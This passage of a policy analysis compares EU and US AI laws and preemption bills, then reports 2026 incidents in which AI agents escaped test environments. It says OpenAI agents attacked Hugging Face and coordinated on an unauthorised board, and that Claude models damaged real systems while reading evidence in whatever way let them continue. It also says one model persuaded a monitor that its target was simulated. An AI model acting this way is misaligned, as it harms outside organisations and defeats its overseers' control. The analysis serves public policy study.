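### Capital and energy

Europe also had much less AI investment than the United States before the Act. Euronews (2026) puts annual venture investment in AI at $60 billion to $70 billion in the United States and $7 billion to $8 billion in the EU. Over the past decade, private investment in AI came to more than $400 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the EU. The ratio is eight or nine to one in both cases. The figures are rough, and the later years make up much of the ten-year total, but they show no obvious break when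 the Act arrived.

Expensive electricity is another disadvantage. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for it as American ones. This might help to explain why Europe trains few frontier models, because electricity prices matter a great deal in choosing where to build a data centre. It does not explain why Meta withheld its models there, since those prices matter very little to a company deciding when to release a finished feature to European users.

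Postponing the high-risk duties will not change either problem. Funcas argues that the delay would not change Europe's problems with capital and scale, or make it competitive with the United States and China.

The Act's own contribution is even harder to isolate because companies outside the EU must also comply if their systems' results affect people there, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes. Like the GDPR, the Act therefore leaves researchers without a clean comparison group.

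### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision that year as very cooperative. Compliance with at least one duty was poor. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had published only brief summaries of their training data, or none.

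On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's annual revenue. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published the required summary.

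Better summaries may not help the people they are meant to serve. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) argues that the Act requires documentation suited to regulators rather than information that others, such as writers and artists, could act on.

The Commission then turned to incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards.

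So far, enforcement has mostly meant asking companies questions. Answering them is probably a small burden for a frontier developer, and it gives a government information that it might otherwise have to take on trust. Enforcement to date is therefore equally weak evidence that binding rules hold back frontier development and that they prevent harm. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

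Enforcing the Act will take skilled staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

The Act may also fail to cover the company tests in which these incidents began. Lawyers cited by Constantin say its exemption for research and testing before release would put those tests outside the Commission's authority. Lawmakers presumably wanted to leave experiments free, as defenders of open-ended development ask, and assumed that a model would be harmless until a company released it. Ball and Ramakrishnan assumed the opposite when they proposed regulating whole companies. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have to amend the Act again to cover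 dangers that arise before release.

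## What American AI laws and preemption attempts show

The EU could revise its AI rules by amending a single law. The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so states have written their own, and people who think regulation is premature have asked Congress to stop the states. This allows comparisons between a heavier and a lighter California bill a year apart, and between state AI laws and the federal proposals to override them.

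### SB 1047 and SB 53

On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Dean Ball had opposed as premature. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. Its main requirements took effect in January 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
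| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Take reasonable care, and hold the model back if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
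| Use inside the company | Same duty of care as for release | Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Both bills also protected employees who report dangers. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have made cloud computing companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

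Fines under SB 1047 could have been much larger than those under SB 53. A developer that spent $500 million on computing power for a model could have owed $50 million under SB 1047 for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a top-tier company's annual revenue.

### Better or only weaker

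Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he later signed, has the same compute threshold and exempts companies with less revenue from most of its duties, so his objection applies to it too.

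The year produced some improvements. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside assessment. SB 53 includes the first three. It also counts computation used for later rounds of training towards the threshold, which matters more now that developers rely on reinforcement learning. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state and federal proposals, notes that the state laws count a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring as a reportable incident.

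SB 53 is also easier to obey. The 2024 bill required "reasonable care" against an AI catastrophe, but nobody could tell a developer exactly what that involved. SB 53 instead requires large companies to publish their own precautions and follow them. The drawback is that a company can limit its obligations by publishing weak precautions.

Waiting therefore seems to have produced a better disclosure law, but one with almost none of the duties that would have restrained developers directly. No test had shown those duties to be useless, and in 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that brought back audits. Someone who thinks disclosure should come first can call this order sensible, but California could have passed the disclosure duties in 2024 and gained a year of information.

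### New York and Colorado

New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way within a few months. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law drops the ban on release and limits repeat fines to $3 million, but it keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them. The law takes effect in January 2027, so the state has not enforced it yet.

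Colorado's 2024 AI law covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies that built or used AI for these decisions would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the system's effects and let people appeal. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new version mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer a human review. It drops the general duty of care and the mandatory assessments.

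Colorado's experience supports the complaint about premature rules better than California's does. Colorado legislators set a deadline for duties they later decided they did not want. But they corrected the mistake before companies had to comply, and it affected one state. Companies that had prepared early lost out, as did applicants who might have benefited from the stronger protections.

### Compliance and companies that might leave

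The evidence on SB 53 is still thin, partly because incident reports are confidential. California's first public summary of them is due in 2027.

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI denied this, saying the plan required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A regulator would therefore have had to interpret a document written by the company it was regulating. Minimum standards for such plans would reduce this problem, but lawmakers would need to know what standards to set.

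OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Nobody can test that prediction because the bill never became law. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco under SB 53, which is weak evidence that disclosure requirements do not drive companies away. The evidence is weak because a company that moved would probably still have to comply if it served customers in California.

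Palantir, a data analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, before Colorado's law had taken effect. Opponents of the law can point to the move, but Palantir did not publicly give regulation as its reason.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, turns the objection to early AI regulation into policy. The clearest example is the moratorium the House passed in 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI, including automated-decision laws like Colorado's, without replacing them with federal safety duties.

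Senators considered cutting the moratorium from ten years to five, then voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among its opponents. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate supporter, voted to remove it. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

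President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the order relied on indirect pressure. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It singled out Colorado's law as an example.

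The first major case came in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law and the Justice Department joined the suit. Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on whether it was constitutional, so the case did not settle how much state regulation the Constitution allows. The threat of losing may have encouraged legislators to replace the law.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It would still let states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

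### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined preemption with federal safety duties in their draft Great American AI Act. The draft includes audit provisions that resemble Ball's proposal and a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

The draft borrowed heavily from the laws it would have overridden. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, much as California does. It would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

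Some state duties would have disappeared without an obvious replacement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office confirming that the freeze would cover a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The transparency reports in the federal draft do not appear to require such summaries.

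It was also unclear which laws the freeze would cover. States could still have regulated how companies use and sell AI, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many laws do not neatly separate use and sale from development. A state could presumably require a company to warn children that they are talking to a chatbot, but a court might treat a requirement to train the chatbot differently as regulation of development.

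The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call reports that Brad Carson, president of ARI, objected that it would turn a minimum standard into "a federal ceiling" by stopping states from going further than Congress. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

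Obernolte and Trahan changed both in July, when they introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table draws on the bill's text and on two summaries from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those that set duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk |
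| Length of the override | Three years | No apparent end date |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Continuing outside assessment | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Stopping a dangerous model | A court can order a company to obey the Act | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |

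The office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the narrower override addressed the central concern of one critic, the consumer group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill.

The new emergency power goes beyond anything in SB 1047. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could restrict it for up to 45 days with a first order and up to another 90 with a final one. To continue the restriction beyond those 135 days, the Secretary would have to justify it again with current facts. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to prove its case, and could later go to court. This process would be far more orderly than the one that removed Fable from the market in June.

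The bill also contains a direct test for excessive regulation. Assessors would ask whether a developer's precautions are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test would protect useful models from a demand for zero risk. But experts disagree so widely about the most extreme AI risks that two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

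### Competing proposals after the midterms

By autumn Congress had several competing plans. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was not precise enough.

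The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, which protects the public better if the danger is real. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before it could stop a model, giving developers more protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the choice because it would have to obey whichever law passed.

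On November 19 three other House members, two Democrats and a Republican, released the outline of a SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The members cited recent incidents in which models had broken out of test environments. Unlike the Obernolte–Trahan bills, their act would be "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules.

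None of these proposals was close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress may be more willing to regulate, but it will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this requirement to favour light rules. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). He had also said that month that he did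 not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, so he might sign a modest bill.

### Whether fifty laws are too many

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty different state laws would together be excessive, even if each one is reasonable. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards for this reason.

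The strength of this argument depends on how much the laws differ:

total cost = cost of the first law + (number of other laws × extra cost of each)

Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue spends $2 million a year complying with the first state AI law. If the other 49 states pass near copies that cost $100,000 each, the total is $6.9 million a year, or 1.4 percent of revenue. If each state's law requires a separate programme as expensive as the first, the total is $100 million, or 20 percent of revenue.

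State laws on frontier AI are much closer to the first case. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists only three, from California, New York and Illinois, and they share most of their definitions and duties. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. The costs would rise if states imposed incompatible requirements, such as different tests for the same danger, but so far they have mostly copied one another.

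Laws on particular uses of AI vary more than frontier laws do, and they often apply to small companies. A startup that sells hiring software might have to give different notices in Colorado, Illinois and New York City. The Obernolte–Trahan bills would mostly leave these laws in place and override the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on companies that can easily afford them. The 2025 moratorium would have helped the startup more but left job applicants with fewer protections.

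### Whether states can test rules cheaply

The opposing argument is that states can try out rules and limit the damage if the rules fail. Colorado's law fits this argument well, because legislators could abandon most of it without needing other states to agree. If the new version takes effect, researchers could compare hiring in Colorado with hiring in similar states that have no such law.

State rules for frontier developers work much less well as experiments. A safety plan published for California can be read by everyone, and a company is unlikely to train a separate model for each state. Economists would therefore have no unaffected group for comparison, as with the GDPR. A bad rule in California could also affect users in other states, who never voted for the legislators who passed it. This is the best reason for a single national standard on development, and it applies even if the state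 laws are identical.

States can still test whether a duty is practical. Under SB 53, large developers have published safety plans without stopping work, though the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex revealed a weakness in letting developers word their own plans. Congress has already taken much of its June draft from state laws. A freeze on state AI laws in 2025 would have prevented most of what states learned and given Congress less to draw on.

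### Preemption as lock-in

A ban on state regulation is meant to preserve developers' freedom, but it also limits how legislators can respond as AI changes. This limit is more serious the longer the ban lasts and the more it covers. If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow 64-fold during a three-year freeze and about a million-fold during a ten-year one. The 2025 moratorium would have committed the country to one policy through far larger changes than those that led SB 1047's critics to call for patience.

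An expiry date on a freeze helps, because states regain their powers if Congress does nothing. But Congress can extend the freeze. In 1998 it barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly renewed the ban and made it permanent in 2016. AI companies used to a freeze would have good reason to ask for the same.

The FRONTIER Act exchanges a broad but temporary override for a narrow one that appears to be permanent. Its federal rules would be fairly easy to update because officials would review the minimum standards for safety plans every year. This makes the Act less rigid than a simple ban on regulation.

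The rules on who must comply are less flexible. The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Officials could exempt models that had fallen behind the frontier, which addresses one complaint about fixed thresholds. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

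States might not be able to fill that gap. The override applies to anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers above the compute threshold. If thieves stole a small but dangerous model, the Act would not require its developer to report the theft, and a state apparently could not impose an AI-specific duty to do so. Congress could fix this by limiting the override to companies that have a matching federal duty.

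## Incidents and safety decisions at AI companies under few binding rules

While Congress debated these bills, AI companies decided for themselves how to test their models and when to release them. Their conduct in 2026 is some of the best evidence on whether waiting is safer than regulating now. That year, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Two of them also held back a model or a training run for safety reasons, apparently without any law requiring it.

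### Break-ins during tests

AI companies test whether a model can hack by giving it exercises in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access. They usually turn off the safeguards used in the public versions to see the most the model can do.

In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from such an environment while looking for answers to an exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated independently and found that about 700 AI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. Some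 agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to join it, while others noted that it was probably unauthorised and carried on.

After OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. It reported three break-ins on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each time, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

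| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Simulated, until it concluded otherwise |
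| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic changed its explanation between the two reports. In July it treated the break-ins mainly as operational failures, because Claude kept writing that everything was simulated. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

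Other developers had similar problems. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a break-in (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

The problem also occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default. A law that only moved testing from companies to a public agency would not have prevented the incident.

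In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar considers the break-ins a failure of containment that established security practice can fix. An analyst in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that Anthropic was boasting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that the OpenAI case hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

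McKerchar's argument fits Anthropic's incidents well, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them. It is less reassuring about OpenAI's, because OpenAI had tested its closed environment beforehand and the models still got out through previously unknown software flaws. Frontier models are becoming much better at finding such flaws.

### Why METR considered the risk low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of July. It rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's guide to the report.

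METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

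This is fairly good evidence that waiting had not become catastrophically dangerous by July 2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2027, because every frontier AI company is trying to make its models more capable. The margin of safety may already have been shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from speeding up AI research, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

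Outsiders can check only part of this. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

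A company can also be wrong about its own safeguards without hiding anything. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun allowing this voluntarily. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has close social ties to AI companies, which METR acknowledges. METR's reviews were critical enough to suggest that it does not simply repeat Anthropic's views, but Gyges is right about authority. METR can publish its criticism, though sometimes only part of it, but it cannot order changes as a bank supervisor can.

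### Decisions to hold back

The same companies also gave up time and money for safety. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Shelving the model is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be, since OpenAI had a finished product to sell. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision does not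 show what the company would do if no replacement were nearly ready.

Anthropic's main decision was to delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of development, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also reassigned more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

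The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It expects a larger effect from Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, if the company keeps this up as AI takes over more of the research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls even this wait hopelessly inadequate.

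The estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the model better from theft and to improve its alignment, and six weeks could be valuable for that even if the rest of the field didn't slow down. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much the delay achieved.

### The collective-action case for binding rules

A company that slows down bears most of the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose three companies are racing. Each one that slows down loses business worth 3 but makes the world safer, which is worth 2 to each of the three.

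| Number that slow down | Result for each company that slows | Result for each company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| One | −1 | 2 |
| Two | 1 | 4 |
| Three | 3 | |

A company gains 1 by not slowing down, whatever the others do. All three therefore race and get 0, although each would get 3 if they all slowed down. A binding rule could make them all slow down. The case for such a rule is stronger once the public is included, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm do not own or run an AI company.

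A voluntary agreement might work too, but Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. American antitrust law generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, so companies that would all welcome a slower pace may be unable to agree on one.

The benefit of a rule depends on how many companies follow it. If one of the three were abroad and ignored it, the other two would still get 1 each. But suppose each company lost 5 by slowing down, instead of 3. If all three complied, each would get 1. If one didn't, the other two would get −1 each and would be better off with no rule. American companies often say that Chinese competition puts them in this position. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

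Amodei also describes an opposing force he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks that person to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such cases, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If a good reputation were worth 2 to a company that slowed down, its payoff for slowing down while others did not would be 1 instead of −1, and no law would be needed.

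There is some support for this. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh, citing Reuters. One morning's share price is weak evidence, though, since the essay contained several other announcements and prices move for many reasons. Amodei evidently does not think reputation is enough, because he asks for legislation in the same essay. He has an interest in such a law, which would bind rivals that have not made Anthropic's promises.

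The estimate of two to three days supports the collective-action argument less than it seems to. Lifland points out that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its other research, so the effect might be small even if Anthropic had no competitors. A law requiring every company to do the same would probably also achieve little. The better argument for a law is that it could require restraint that no company would risk alone. For example, Amodei proposes waiting periods of 60 to 90 days for all companies, while Anthropic is trying 14 days.

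Lawmakers would also have to decide what to require. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. A precise safety standard could therefore be premature even if some binding rule is justified. This would be less of a problem for a duty to share evidence. Such a duty might also help with Anthropic's redactions, because a company that will not reveal research secrets to its competitors could still show them to a regulator in confidence.

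### Whether the companies corrected themselves

Opponents of early rules can point out how quickly the companies responded. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face and announced its involvement the next day. Nine days later, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test runs, published its findings and urged other developers to search theirs. Both companies isolated their tests more strictly and extended their monitoring. Anthropic's newer models behaved better in simulations of the incident, but they still did not behave well.

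This is close to what Collingridge recommended, since the mistakes came to light within months and were easy to correct. Researchers also learned things from them that nobody drafting a law a few years earlier could have known. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI agents would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are advanced enough for researchers to use extra time well.

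Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Anthropic's first break-in happened in January, but the company found it only in August, while collecting records for METR. It had missed those records in its first search.

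Companies also chose how much to reveal. OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything after publishing its full technical report, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

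Voluntary reporting can put the companies that search hardest for problems at a disadvantage. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million records and published an unflattering account of its own model. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and might have seemed safer. A duty to report would reduce this disadvantage only if it also required companies to search.

### The law at the time

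The companies were already subject to some rules. California's SB 53 was in force, but it generally requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of these break-ins probably fell outside that definition. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until August and might have no authority over tests run before a model's release.

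Older laws also applied. American law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but the main federal offences require intent, and it is unclear whether a company intends what its model does during a test. Victims could sue for negligence, and privacy laws can require a company to report stolen personal data. The events of 2026 therefore show how companies behaved under general law and light disclosure rules, but not how they would have behaved with no rules or strict ones.

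### What a few disclosed incidents cannot show

The incidents also do not show how often models misbehave. The three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006, according to TechSpot, or about one in 23,500. The British institute's figure was 9 out of 43, or about one in five. Anthropic's records covered many models and tests, while the institute tested one unusually reckless model with internet access deliberately switched on. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary use, in which people do not ask the model to attack anything and its safeguards are on.

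One year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even a yearly risk of 10 percent would leave a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe that year.

It is also hard to tell which laws would have prevented the break-ins. A duty to publish safety plans would not have corrected a badly configured test. A duty to monitor every test might have stopped OpenAI's agents, since OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tried a similar monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it after accepting the model's argument that the target was simulated. Another new Anthropic system, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. Under a law passed in 2025 that required only the first kind of system, companies would have caught only one of the year's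 two most serious incidents.
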